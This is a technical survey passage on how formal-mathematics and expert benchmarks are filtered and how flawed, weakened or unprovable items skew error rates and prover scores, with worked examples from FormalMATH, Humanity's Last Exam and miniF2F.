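Yang and colleagues developed the rules for constructing TCSAlgBench on 21 of its 398 challenges. They then reviewed 40 others and judged all of them faithful and self-contained. This result puts the upper limit on the share of faulty challenges at about 7%, so around 25 of the 337 they did not review could still be faulty. The limit assumes a random sample, but Yang and colleagues say only that they chose the 40 across topics. It also applies only to the challenges in ordinary language, not to the 221 Lean versions.

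The calculation has to exclude the 21 development challenges. Yang and colleagues could revise their rules whenever one of these challenges came out badly, so good results on them are weak evidence of how the rules work elsewhere. Including them would give 61 challenges without a fault and lower the upper limit to 4.8%, but it would not strengthen the evidence about new challenges.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every flaw. Suppose that they notice a share s of the flawed items and wrongly flag a share f of the sound ones. The share they flag will then be, on average, rs + (1 − r)f, so

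r = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

If reviewers catch 80% of flawed items, wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, and flag 10% of all items, the estimated error rate is 6.7%. When reviewers find no flaws in 40 items, the upper limit on the error rate is 7% if they notice every flaw and 9% if they notice 80% of them. A benchmark builder can estimate the share of flaws reviewers notice by secretly mixing in statements with known errors, though artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

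An overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups of problems. Only 67 of FormalMATH's problems come from HARDMath, a set of advanced applied problems, so a random sample of 300 would include about four of them. To learn much about such a small group, a builder has to sample it separately. The overall rate is then the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size.

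## What proportion of problems survives each stage

The *survival rate* of a stage is the share of items entering it that pass. The *cumulative* survival rate is the share of the original pool that remains after that stage. Few papers report both rates for every stage, and some published figures are easy to misread.

### The FormalMATH figures

Yu and colleagues report the share of FormalMATH's original pool that remained after each stage: 92.4% after compiling, 32.7% after the semantic check, 30.1% after the disproof filter and 21.7% after expert review. The 32.7% seems to be a misprint for 31.7%, because the paper also reports losses of 60.7% at the semantic check and 1.6% at the disproof filter. Subtracting 60.7 from 92.4 gives 31.7, and subtracting another 1.6 gives the reported 30.1.

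These losses are shares of the whole pool, not of the statements that entered each stage. Earlier stages had removed most of the pool before the disproof filter ran, so the 1.6% it removed is about 5% of the statements it tested.

Of the original statements, 30.1% passed the automated stages and 21.7% also passed expert review. Dividing 21.7 by 30.1 gives the paper's headline figure of 72.09%, so that figure is the share of machine-approved statements that the experts accepted. The abstract describes it as the share retained "before manual verification", which sounds as if 72% of the statements passed the automated stages.

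FormalMATH took its problems from seven collections that contain about 25,600 problems in total. Since 5,560 is 21.7% of that, the percentages appear to be shares of source problems. If so, 92.4% of the source problems had at least one candidate statement that compiled, which is fairly easy to achieve when several models each write several candidates.

### Four pipelines compared

The table sets FormalMATH beside three other pipelines. Counts marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages.

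| Pipeline | Stage | Items left | Survival at this stage | Cumulative survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | Source problems | about 25,600 | | 100% |
| | Compiling | about 23,600 | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| | Unanimous semantic check | about 8,100 | 34.3% | 31.7% |
| | Disproof filter | about 7,700 | 95.0% | 30.1% |
| | Expert review | 5,560 | 72.1% | 21.7% |
| MSC-180 | Candidate statements | 16,949 | | 100% |
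| | Compiling | 13,845 | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| | Semantic check by one model | 6,071 | 43.8% | 35.8% |
| | Selection and rewriting | 180 | Not a filter | Not a filter |
| MathlibLemma | Statements proposed by a model | 9,148 | | 100% |
| | Judged true by a model | 6,150 | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| | Compiling, with repair | 4,317 | 70.2% | 47.2% |
| | Triviality test | 4,028 | 93.3% | 44.0% |
| TCSAlgBench, Lean supplement | Source theorems | 398 | | 100% |
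| | Compiling and semantic checks, with revision | 221 | 55.5% | 55.5% |

Li and colleagues wanted only three propositions per field for MSC-180, so the last step selected propositions rather than testing them. The survival rate of about 1% (180 of 16,949) therefore mostly reflects that target, and it would have doubled if they had kept six per field.

TCSAlgBench's single figure, 55.5%, combines several tests. For each of the two semantic checks, Yang and colleagues asked three copies of GPT-5.5 and three of Opus 4.8 to vote, and required at least two votes in favour from each model. If only one model's panel fell short, and by a single vote, the pipeline drew a new panel once and kept whichever panel had more votes in favour. This rule keeps some good statements that would have failed by bad luck, but it also gives bad ones a second chance to pass. Yang and colleagues describe the 55.5%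 as a diagnostic of how construction went, not a measure of accuracy.

### Why the rates are not comparable

Ranking these pipelines by their last column would be a mistake, first because the denominators differ. Li and colleagues generated 20 candidates for each proposition, so their 16,949 candidates came from about 850 propositions. The 6,071 candidates that passed both automated stages are 36% of the candidates. They could belong to as few as 304 propositions, if every candidate for those propositions passed, or to almost all 850. The survival rate per proposition is therefore between 36% and 100%, and only the per-proposition rate could be compared with FormalMATH's.

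*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of Lean statements with proofs for training provers. For the hardest part of the set, a language model wrote four variants of each of 328,966 problems, and a variant was kept only if a prover found a proof that Lean accepted. That left 338,683 variants, a survival rate of 26% relative to the 1.32 million variants written, or 103% relative to the original problems.

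The number of attempts matters as much. *CriticLean* ran the same translation model, compiler and trained critic on 500 problems and counted how many had an accepted statement as it allowed more attempts.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Problems with an accepted statement | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 12.6% |
| 5 | 137 | 27.4% |
| 10 | 170 | 34.0% |
| 50 | 229 | 45.8% |
| 100 | 245 | 49.0% |
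| 200 | 264 | 52.8% |

The same pipeline can therefore correctly report a survival rate of 13% or 53%, depending on the number of attempts per problem. The gains from extra attempts shrink quickly. If every attempt had an independent 12.6% chance of success, five attempts would have been enough for 49% of the problems, but reaching that level took a hundred. Going from 100 to 200 attempts added only 19 problems. Evidently the translator can handle some problems and hardly any of the others, so a survival rate reported without the number of attempts is of little use for judging either the translator or the filter.

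Some teams also repair statements instead of discarding them. *FMC* (2025), a collection of translated competition problems, uses a repair loop like the one described earlier. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in computational and applied mathematics, starts filtering before translation. Reviewers mark each source problem as accept, revise or hold, and the team excludes those that remain unsatisfactory. A survival rate counted from translation onward would leave out these losses.

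Repair can bring the survival rate close to 100%. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, includes a benchmark of 200 Lean statements. Of these, 178 needed no repair, 20 needed one round and 2 needed two. Discarding every statement that failed its first review would have left 178, or 89%. In the final verdicts, 61 of the 200 statements still had one or two minor problems, but none had a problem that the reviewers considered essential to fix.

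Stages with similar names can test different things. In MathlibLemma, the judge runs before the compiler and ignores errors in the Lean code, because a later stage repairs them. It has no source problems to compare with, since GPT-5.1 invented the statements. Liu and colleagues had it check only whether each statement was mathematically correct. Its 67% therefore measures something different from the 34% at FormalMATH's semantic check, where a true statement could still fail if it departed from its source.

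### Which problems disappear

The rates are easier to compare within one pipeline, because every problem goes through the same stages. FormalMATH's judges approved 4.63% of the HARDMath problems and about 30% of the school competition problems. Yu and colleagues also list the size of each source and how many of its problems reached the finished benchmark, so the overall survival rates can be calculated, although two of the source sizes are rounded.

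| Source | Level | Problems | In FormalMATH | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-Math | School competition | 934 | 371 | 39.7% |
| BlueMO | School competition | 3,024 | 1,099 | 36.3% |
| U-Math | Undergraduate | 1,100 | 358 | 32.5% |
| Omni-MATH | School competition | about 4,430 | 1,210 | 27.3% |
| Numina-Olympiad | School competition | about 11,800 | 2,409 | 20.4% |
| HARDMath | Undergraduate | 1,466 | 67 | 4.6% |
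| DEMIMATH | Undergraduate | 2,830 | 46 | 1.6% |

Yu and colleagues say that the models agreed much less often on undergraduate problems than on school problems. That holds for HARDMath, and presumably for DEMIMATH, but not for U-Math. Almost a third of U-Math's problems passed every stage, so the judges must have approved at least that many, more than the 30% for school competitions. The level of a problem therefore can't fully explain the differences in agreement.

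The type of problem may matter more. DEMIMATH consists of problems in mathematical analysis, such as finding the limit of an expression that contains an integral. HARDMath asks for formulas that approximate an integral or an equation's solution under extreme conditions. To state such a problem in Lean, a translator has to choose among several possible meanings of "approximately equal". The judges have to be unanimous, and they are likely to disagree about some of these meanings.

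MathlibLemma shows the same skew at every stage. Its statements fall into three groups: foundational (such as real analysis and basic probability), applied (such as information theory and convex analysis) and abstract (such as category theory and algebraic topology).

| Group | Proposed | Judged true | Compiling | Left after triviality test | Cumulative survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 3,427 | 2,447 | 1,887 | 1,809 | 52.8% |
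| Applied | 2,591 | 1,726 | 1,219 | 1,139 | 44.0% |
| Abstract | 3,130 | 1,977 | 1,211 | 1,080 | 34.5% |

Abstract statements passed less often than foundational ones with the judge (63% against 71%) and with the compiler (61% against 77%), and, as mentioned earlier, more of them failed the triviality test. These modest differences multiply across stages, so a builder who looks at each stage alone could easily miss how far the mix has shifted.

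The Lean supplement to TCSAlgBench kept 61 of 101 theorems in learning theory but only 11 of 33 in differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without exposing individuals. With so few differential privacy theorems, chance could account for part of the difference. Yang and colleagues note that broader coverage of theoretical computer science in Lean needs specialised definitions and supporting libraries. A lack of these may affect some topics more than others.

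### What the losses do to coverage

Undergraduate problems make up 21% of FormalMATH's sources but 8.5% of the finished benchmark. U-Math's share of these undergraduate problems rose from 20% in the sources to 76% in the benchmark. A score on the undergraduate portion therefore mostly measures performance on U-Math, a collection that happened to translate well.

This can change a score a great deal without a single flawed item. Suppose that a prover can solve 30% of U-Math problems and 3% of those from HARDMath and DEMIMATH, whether or not they survive filtering. Its score on FormalMATH's undergraduate problems would be

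(358 × 30% + 113 × 3%) / 471 = 23.5%.

On the original mix of undergraduate problems it would be

(1,100 × 30% + 4,296 × 3%) / 5,396 = 8.5%.

The solve rates here are invented, but real solve rates can differ this much between topics. Yu and colleagues found that Goedel-Prover, an open prover, given 32 attempts at each problem, solved about 34% of FormalMATH's precalculus problems, 2% of its differentiation problems and none of its integration problems.

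A benchmark user could correct for the changed mix by giving each source its original weight, but this works badly when few problems are left. If a prover solves 5 of the 46 DEMIMATH problems, its score is 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 23%. Reweighting would magnify that uncertainty by making the 46 problems stand in for 2,830. It also assumes that the remaining problems resemble the ones that were removed. They probably don't, since they are the 1.6% that were easiest for models to translate and agree on.

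Builders can also protect coverage during construction. Li and colleagues fixed the number of propositions per field in advance and rewrote the Lean themselves, so bad model translations could not eliminate a field. This made the benchmark much smaller. TCSAlgBench uses all 398 theorems for its main evaluation, which asks for proofs in ordinary language, so the loss of 177 Lean statements affects only the supplement. Yuan and colleagues kept the MathAdv problems that Lean's libraries could not yet express, used them in other tests, and left their Lean versions for later releases.

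### What a low survival rate means

A stage can reject most of its input because the input is poor or because the filter is strict. Leang and colleagues give a fairly clear example of the first. They turned existing collections of mathematics problems into Lean statements and gave a prover two attempts at each, which produced accepted proofs for 28.1% of 852,641 items. They then had language models write simpler problems, each based on the step where a failed proof had broken down. Of 331,069 such problems, 79.2% passed. Passing still required a proof that Lean accepts, so the higher rate comes mainly from easier input. This kind of filter therefore also removes sound problems that are too hard for the prover, which is tolerable in training data but would defeat the purpose of a benchmark.

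To measure how strict MathlibLemma's judge was, Liu and colleagues examined 53 of the statements it had rejected and found that 46% were correct. The judge rejected 2,998 statements in all, so if the sample is representative, it rejected roughly 1,400 correct ones, about 15% of everything the pipeline had proposed.

Whether losing sound statements matters depends on what the alternative costs. Liu and colleagues spent about $200 on model calls to produce their 4,028 statements, or about five cents each, so they could replace a lost statement cheaply. For FormalMATH, the alternative was to pay experts to review more statements. At $6.89 per statement, having them read one compiling statement for each of the 23,600 problems would have cost about $163,000 instead of about $53,000. The extra review would have recovered some of the sound statements that the judges rejected, but the number is unknown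 because Yu and colleagues report no audit of the rejections.

None of this reveals how many flawed items are left. In the notation used earlier for semantic checks, where p is the faithful share of the candidates and the filter accepts a share a of the faithful ones and a share m of the others,

survival rate = pa + (1 − p)m.

Different values of p, a and m can give the same survival rate. Suppose one translator produces 320 faithful statements out of 1,000, and its judge accepts 288 of them along with 12 unfaithful ones. Another translator produces 100 faithful statements out of 1,000, and a more lenient judge accepts 90 of them along with 210 unfaithful ones. Both pipelines have a survival rate of 30%, but 4% of the survivors are flawed in the first and 70% in the second.

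*CriticLean* found that the share of correct statements varied widely between sources, even with the same pipeline. The pipeline produced a training set of 285,957 statements from a dozen sources, and human reviewers rated samples from most of them. The share judged correct ranged from 69% for one collection of school problems to 100% for two others. It was 73% for AoPS, a set of olympiad-level problems that supplied 70% of the statements. Weighting each source by its size gives about 77% overall, by a standard described in the paper as particularly stringent.

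HARDMath is a good test of whether the problems that pass a strict filter are mostly valid. If the 4.63% approval rate refers to all 1,466 of its problems, the judges approved about 68. FormalMATH contains 67 of them, so the disproof filter and the experts together removed about one. Across the whole benchmark, those two stages removed almost a third of the problems the judges had approved. Either the approved HARDMath problems were unusually good, or the experts, who were chosen for their olympiad results, found it harder to spot errors in this kind of mathematics.

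One of the survivors, an example printed by Yu and colleagues, points towards the second explanation. The task is to approximate an integral I(x) with a formula that is accurate as x grows without limit, and the answer is √(65π) / (10√x). The Lean version requires a proof that, for every ε > 0, the integral and the formula differ by less than ε once x is large enough. But both shrink to zero as x grows, so their difference would too with any number in place of 65. A prover only has to show that the integral tends to zero, not how fast. A faithful version would require the ratio of the two to approach 1. The Lean statement is therefore weaker than the original problem, yet it survived filtering that removed more than 95% of the problems in its group.

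## Why selecting hard problems raises the share of wrong ones

A problem that every current model solves can't show which model is better, so some benchmark builders run several models on the candidate problems and keep only the ones the models fail. The triviality test described earlier is a mild form of this. Selecting for difficulty raises the share of flawed problems, because models also fail when the answer key is wrong or the Lean statement is unprovable.

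### How much the flawed share rises

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 problems are flawed, and that a model fails 98% of the flawed problems and 20% of the sound ones. (It might solve the other 2% of flawed problems by making the same mistake as the answer key.) A benchmark builder who keeps only the problems the model fails will keep 49 flawed problems and 190 sound ones. The flawed share rises from 5% to 49/239, or 20.5%.

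In general, let q be the flawed share of the pool, x the share of flawed items that the model fails, and y the share of sound items that it fails. By Bayes' rule,

flawed share of kept items = qx / [qx + (1 − q)y].

A better model fails fewer sound problems, but it still can't prove a false statement. As models improve, y falls while x stays near 100%, so the flawed share of the kept items grows. In the table, q is 5% and x is 98%.

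| Sound problems that the model fails | Problems kept, out of 1,000 | Flawed share of kept problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 524 | 9.4% |
| 20% | 239 | 20.5% |
| 5% | 97 | 50.8% |
| 1% | 59 | 83.8% |

Keeping only problems that several models fail has a similar effect. If a second model fails all 49 of the flawed problems in the first example but only half of the 190 sound ones, the flawed share rises from 20.5% to 34%.

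Selecting the problems that a weak prover fails raises the flawed share only slightly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable benchmark statements and ran two small provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. If these provers failed sound problems in general at the same rates, 85% and 90%, selecting their failures would raise a flawed share of 5% to just under 6%. If a prover failed only 5% of sound problems, the same selection would raise the share to 51%.

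### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects, graded by final answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening step that tested each submission on models such as GPT-4o and o1. A free-form question went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if only one model answered it correctly, since that model might have guessed.

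Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions (19%) passed this screen. If 5% of the attempts were flawed and the models failed 98% of those, Bayes' rule implies that roughly 26% of the questions that passed were flawed (0.05 × 0.98 / 0.19). This calculation treats each attempt as a separate question, although some may have been reworded versions of earlier ones. Rewording a question until the models fail it could easily make it more ambiguous.

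Human reviewers then cut the 13,000 questions to 2,500 in two rounds. They did not have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is rarely enough to tell whether the answer key is right for a question that several leading models failed.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that 29 ± 3.7% had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed evidence. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of terrestrial noble gases leave it out. It blamed these errors on the incentive to write questions that models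 fail, which it thought had encouraged trick questions.

Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. Their own further review found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% overall and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. They argued that such rates are normal for expert-level benchmarks and depend on the review method. If a single dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, the 18% would become 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they intend to keep updating.

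Other groups have released corrected versions. FutureHouse published a subset of 149 biology and chemistry questions that its experts and software had validated. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, confirming 668 without changes, revising 1,143 (46%) and leaving 689 as uncertain. The 46% is not an estimate of the share of flawed questions, because it includes questions with an error only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores.

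Seven models scored between 8% and 20% on text-only questions before the problem or answer was corrected, and between 43% and 52% afterward. Models had suggested some of the corrections, which could have inflated the later scores, although experts made the final decisions. The seven models therefore failed 80% to 92% of the flawed questions, somewhat less than the 98% assumed above. Using a failure rate of 85% in the first example would lower the flawed share only from 20.5% to 18%.

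### The failures of a strong model

Bayes' rule also gives the share of flawed problems among those a strong model fails on a finished benchmark, because reading only the failures selects problems in the same way as keeping only the failures when building a benchmark.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) took four question sets and had physicists examine every question that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on all attempts.

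| Benchmark | Questions | Always failed | Flawed question or key | Correct answer marked wrong | Real mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |

Only 12 of the 250 failures were real mistakes by the model. The grading programs for PRISM-Physics and PHYBench often rejected correct formulas written in a different form from the expected one. Formal benchmarks largely avoid this problem because Lean's kernel accepts any valid proof.

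UGPhysics consists of undergraduate exercises. At least 18% of its sampled questions are flawed, as are 82% of those the model failed. For HLE physics, the figures are at least 43% and 88%. The overall shares are minimums because the physicists did not examine questions the model solved. Selection for difficulty could explain HLE's higher overall share, but its contributors also wrote new questions instead of using established exercises, which may have introduced more errors.

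After the physicists removed the 86 flawed HLE questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of this rise was inevitable, since they removed only questions the model had failed.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a lower error rate for HLE physics. The researchers closely reviewed 99 text-only, multi-step reasoning questions and found an incorrect or unphysical reference answer in 16. They did not restrict the review to questions that a model had failed. They later dropped another 11 questions, some ill-posed. Ansari and colleagues also counted ambiguous wording and missing assumptions as flaws, so the two studies differ in standards as well as samples.

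The flawed share also tends to rise with how strongly a model disagrees with the answer key. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) examined sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled "positive" or "negative", for which a 70-billion-parameter model gave the recorded label a very low probability. The label was wrong for 67% of the 136 sentences with a probability below about 5%, and for 75% of the 45 with a probability below about 0.7%.

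MathlibLemma provides some evidence from formal mathematics. Experts examined 138 statements that models had failed to prove and could not prove 31 of them (22%), a much smaller flawed share than in HLE physics. The formula predicts a smaller share for weaker provers because they also fail to prove many sound statements.

### Keeping only the items that models get right

Some builders do the opposite and discard items that models fail. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions about undesirable AI behaviour, each with one "misaligned" option. It ran three models ten times on each question and rejected the question if any model chose the misaligned option more than 20% of the time, treating this as strong evidence of ambiguity. But a model may also choose that option because the model really is misaligned in that respect, so this filter can remove the questions most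 useful to such a benchmark.

In formal mathematics, a benchmark builder can keep only statements that a prover has proved, as Leang and colleagues did for their training data. The table applies both rules to an invented pool of 1,000 statements. The prover fails on all the unprovable statements, 10% of the weakened or vacuous ones, and 20% of the sound ones. The last column shows the effect of also requiring an existing Lean proof by someone else, assuming every provable statement has one.

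| Kind of statement | In the pool | Prover fails | Prover succeeds | Prover fails, but a reference proof exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakened or vacuous | 20 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Sound | 950 | 190 | 760 | 190 |
| Flawed share | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

Keeping only the statements the prover proved removes every unprovable statement, but also the 190 sound statements that were hardest for the prover. It leaves most of the weakened and vacuous statements in place, and because the prover has already solved everything that remains, the benchmark can't measure its progress. Keeping only the statements it failed to prove removes most of the weakened and vacuous statements but none of the unprovable ones.

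Requiring models to agree on an answer has a similar drawback, and the agreed answer can still be wrong. For HLE-Verified, Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times. They sent some questions back to experts when strong models consistently failed, but did not treat agreement among the models as proof that the answer key was right.

### Checking after selection

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of flawed items and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. In the first example, reviewing the 239 selected problems would leave about 10 flawed and 180 sound ones, so about 5% of those left would be flawed. Reviewing all 1,000 problems first and then selecting the hard ones would give the same result if the reviewers were equally accurate on hard and easy problems.

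Reviewing after selection is still the better choice, because reviewers read 239 problems instead of 1,000 and can spend about four times as long on each. It also avoids a misleading error rate. If review comes first, only 1.1% of the problems that pass are flawed, and a builder might publish that figure even though selection then raises the share to 5%. HLE's reviewers worked after selection, but the five-minute limit removed much of the advantage.

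Benchmark builders can also use model failures to choose which items experts review. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) does this for a test of which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. Several models ranked 4,917 items by how strongly their predictions contradicted the recorded label. Experts reviewed only the most suspicious items and decided the new labels themselves. On the 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. The authors acknowledge that errors may remain among the items the models did not flag. In a formal benchmark, these missed errors would include vacuous and weakened statements that provers solve easily.

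Two pipelines for producing training data have a language model judge difficulty by reading a problem, instead of running a prover on it. *EvolProver* (2025) uses separate prompts to ask whether a statement is correct and whether it is easy. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) instructs the model not to call a problem simple if it involves certain topics, such as integers or complex numbers, because an argument that is easy on paper can still be hard to write in Lean. Under this approach, an unprovable statement doesn't automatically count as hard, but the selection depends on how well the model estimates difficulty.

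### Requiring a reference proof

Builders can also require every problem to have a proof that Lean accepts. This keeps out every unprovable statement, however hard the problem is, but reviewers still have to look for vacuous and weakened ones.

For *FormalProofBench* (2026), six doctoral students and other experts chose and formalized 200 problems above olympiad level. They selected only problems whose proofs they judged could be written with the current Mathlib, and a second round of human review followed. Choosing problems by level avoids the bias from selecting failures. Judging that a proof is possible takes much less work than writing one, but the judgement can be wrong, particularly if the Lean statement differs slightly from the theorem the expert has in mind.

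The last column of the earlier table is optimistic because it assumes a reference proof for all 190 hard, sound statements. If people could supply proofs for only 100 of them, the benchmark would lose 90 sound problems, probably including many of the hardest. *OpenFrontiers* reports Lean proofs for 50 of its 200 benchmark statements, obtained using public proofs or recomputed certificates. Open problems have no reference proof, so for open yes-or-no questions the builders ran automated proof attempts with each possible answer. None of these attempts proved or refuted a statement, which makes a very easy proof or disproof less likely but does not rule out a translation error with subtler consequences.

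## How flawed problems change a model's score

Among flawed problems that survive filtering, weakened and vacuous statements raise a model's score, and unprovable ones lower it. The net effect depends on how many there are of each kind and on how good the prover is.

### The observed score as a weighted average

Let s be the sound share of a benchmark's items, w the weakened or vacuous share, and u the unprovable share. If a prover solves a share a of the sound items and a share b of the weakened ones, then

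observed score = sa + wb + u × 0.

Suppose that 76% of the items are sound and the prover solves 60% of them, that 20% are weakened and it solves 85% of those, and that 4% are unprovable. The observed score is

0.76 × 60% + 0.20 × 85% = 62.6%.

The true score is what the prover would get if someone repaired every flawed item. If the repaired items are as hard on average as the sound ones, the true score equals a, which is 60%. The observed score is therefore only 2.6 points too high, even though almost a quarter of the items are flawed. Two larger errors partly cancel:

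observed score − true score = w(b − a) − ua = 5.0 − 2.4 = 2.6 points.

This agreement is mostly luck. The table keeps the same benchmark and changes only the prover.

| Sound items solved (true score) | Weakened items solved | Observed score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 15.6% | +5.6 |
| 60% | 85% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| 90% | 96% | 87.6% | −2.4 |
| 99% | 100% | 95.2% | −3.8 |

A strong prover gains little from weakened statements because it would have solved most of the originals anyway, but it loses nearly the full 4 points on unprovable statements. So no single correction works for every prover's score.

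Removing only one kind of flaw can also make a score less accurate. If this benchmark's builder deletes the unprovable items but leaves the weakened ones, the 60% prover's score rises to 62.6/0.96 = 65.2%, and the error doubles from 2.6 to 5.2 points. A disproof filter has this effect when the semantic check before it lets many weakened statements through.

### What the corrections to miniF2F did

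In the most thorough re-scoring of a formal benchmark, Ospanov and colleagues corrected over 300 of miniF2F's 488 Lean statements and released two new versions. In v2s (s for "simplified"), they fixed mistakes in the natural-language wording and made each Lean statement match it. If the old Lean statement contained the answer, the v2s wording does too. In v2c (c for "competition"), they restored the original wording of the IMO and American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems, so the prover has to find the answer or choose among the options.

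Sixteen statements were found to be unprovable, 13 in the test half and 3 in the validation half. One of them was missing a pair of parentheses in a product. The weakened statements were sorted into "simplified" and "excessively simplified", depending on how far the goal had changed. The test half has 40 simplified statements and 45 excessively simplified ones.

They then gave five provers 32 attempts at each Lean statement, before and after correction. On the old test half, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 73 of the 85 weakened statements, none of the 13 unprovable ones and about 106 of the other 146. Its observed score was therefore

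(106 + 73 + 0) / 244 = 73.4%.

On v2s, the model solved 56 of the 85 problems whose statements had been weakened, 5 of the 13 that had been unprovable, and about 105 of the other 146, for a score of 68%. The weakened statements had raised its earlier score by 7 points, and the unprovable ones had lowered it by 2.

The next table gives the same breakdown for all five provers. The totals come from the published percentages, and the last group is the remainder, assuming the other groups do not overlap.

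| Prover | Solved, old test half | Change on 85 weakened | Change on 13 unprovable | Change on 146 others | Solved, v2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 122 | −17 | +4 | −9 | 100 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 142 | −26 | +4 | −2 | 118 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 159 | −15 | +5 | −5 | 144 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 179 | −17 | +5 | −1 | 166 |
| Goedel-V2-7B | 200 | −10 | +8 | −17 | 181 |

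For the first four provers, most of the drop comes from the weakened statements, as the formula predicts. But for Goedel-V2-7B, the losses on weakened statements and the gains on repaired ones nearly cancel, and 17 of the 19 problems it lost are not in any of the flawed groups.

Those groups contain 185 statements across both halves, so at least 115 of the statements that Ospanov and colleagues corrected fall outside them. A rewrite can make a statement harder for a prover without changing what it means. Even some statements that they classify as simplified are arguably faithful. For instance, the old version of one AMC problem expressed the base-2 logarithm of 80 as log 80 / log 2. The new version uses Mathlib's function for logarithms to a given base, which Mathlib defines as that same quotient. Three of the provers failed on the new version.

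Another problem asks for the distance between the two points where y = x² meets x + y = 1. The old version describes the points by four real coordinates, a, b, c and d, and requires a proof that the distance formula gives √10. Ospanov and colleagues call this excessively simplified. Their version defines the two curves as sets in Mathlib's Euclidean plane and uses Mathlib's distance function. Many mathematicians would regard the old version as a good translation, since introducing coordinates is the obvious first step. Some of the drop in scores therefore comes from removing real shortcuts, and some comes from stating problems in a less convenient form.

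Some provers may also score lower on corrected statements because they learned the old ones in training. Ospanov and colleagues note that developers often reuse miniF2F's validation half for training. On the 36 excessively simplified statements in that half, Goedel-V2-7B fell from 31 solved to 19 after correction, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL fell from 26 to 7. On the 45 in the test half, Goedel-V2-7B fell only from 42 to 36. The corrections in the two halves may also differ in difficulty, which could explain the difference.

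The drop is largest on olympiad problems. On v2c, the two strongest provers solved about half as many IMO problems as before, but scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) hardly changed. This is expected, since most of the v2c corrections concern IMO and AMC problems. *Goedel-Prover-V2* independently reports at least three IMO problems in miniF2F whose Lean statements are weaker than the source or do not match it.

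The corrected versions also have flaws. In the v2c version of the logarithm problem, the prover must show that the value is 2, 4, 6, 30 or 32, but the options in the competition include 0, 1 and log₂ 5. The statement is still provable because the correct answer, 2, is on both lists. More seriously, Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified three counterexamples in v2s and three in v2c, although Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a Lean proof for every problem. A statement can't have both a proof and a counterexample, so the two teams may have examined different releases.

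Scores on v2c also depend on someone checking the answers provers fill in. For Problem 5 of IMO 1997, the prover must supply the set of all pairs of positive integers (x, y) with x^(y²) = y^x and prove it correct. As with CombiBench, a circular answer would make the proof trivial. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, does not count outputs with circular answers as solutions. It fixes the answer in advance or adds conditions the answer must satisfy, and excludes a problem if doing so would remove the mathematical question.

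### Scores when the system also translates the problem

Ospanov and colleagues also tested complete pipelines that start from the natural-language statement of each problem, as a contestant would. A translation model produced up to 128 Lean versions of each problem. Experts rather than a language-model judge decided whether a translation was faithful, and a prover then had 32 attempts at the chosen version.

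The results were scored under two rules. The full-credit rule counts every proof that Lean accepts. The strict rule also requires that the statement not excessively simplify the original problem. The table gives the test results for the best pair, the Kimina autoformalizer with Goedel-V2-7B.

| Version of the test half | Full credit | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old miniF2F | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| v2s | 74.2% | 69.7% |
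| v2c | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the old version, the strict rule removed credit for 69 of 189 proofs. Mistranslation can't explain all of these, because the experts judged only 23 of Kimina's translations of this half unfaithful. Many of the rest presumably matched the old wording, which was easier or less complete than the competition problem.

Correcting the benchmark raised the strict score from 49.2% to 69.7%, even though the number of accepted proofs fell from 189 to 181. The strict score rose because only 11 of those 181 proofs were of excessively simplified statements. The original strict score is therefore a poor estimate of what the prover could do with properly worded problems, and the original score of 77.5%, which counts all accepted proofs, includes many proofs of easier ones. For this pair, the strict v2s score of 69.7% is probably the most informative of the three, though v2s still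 gives away answers that contestants had to find.

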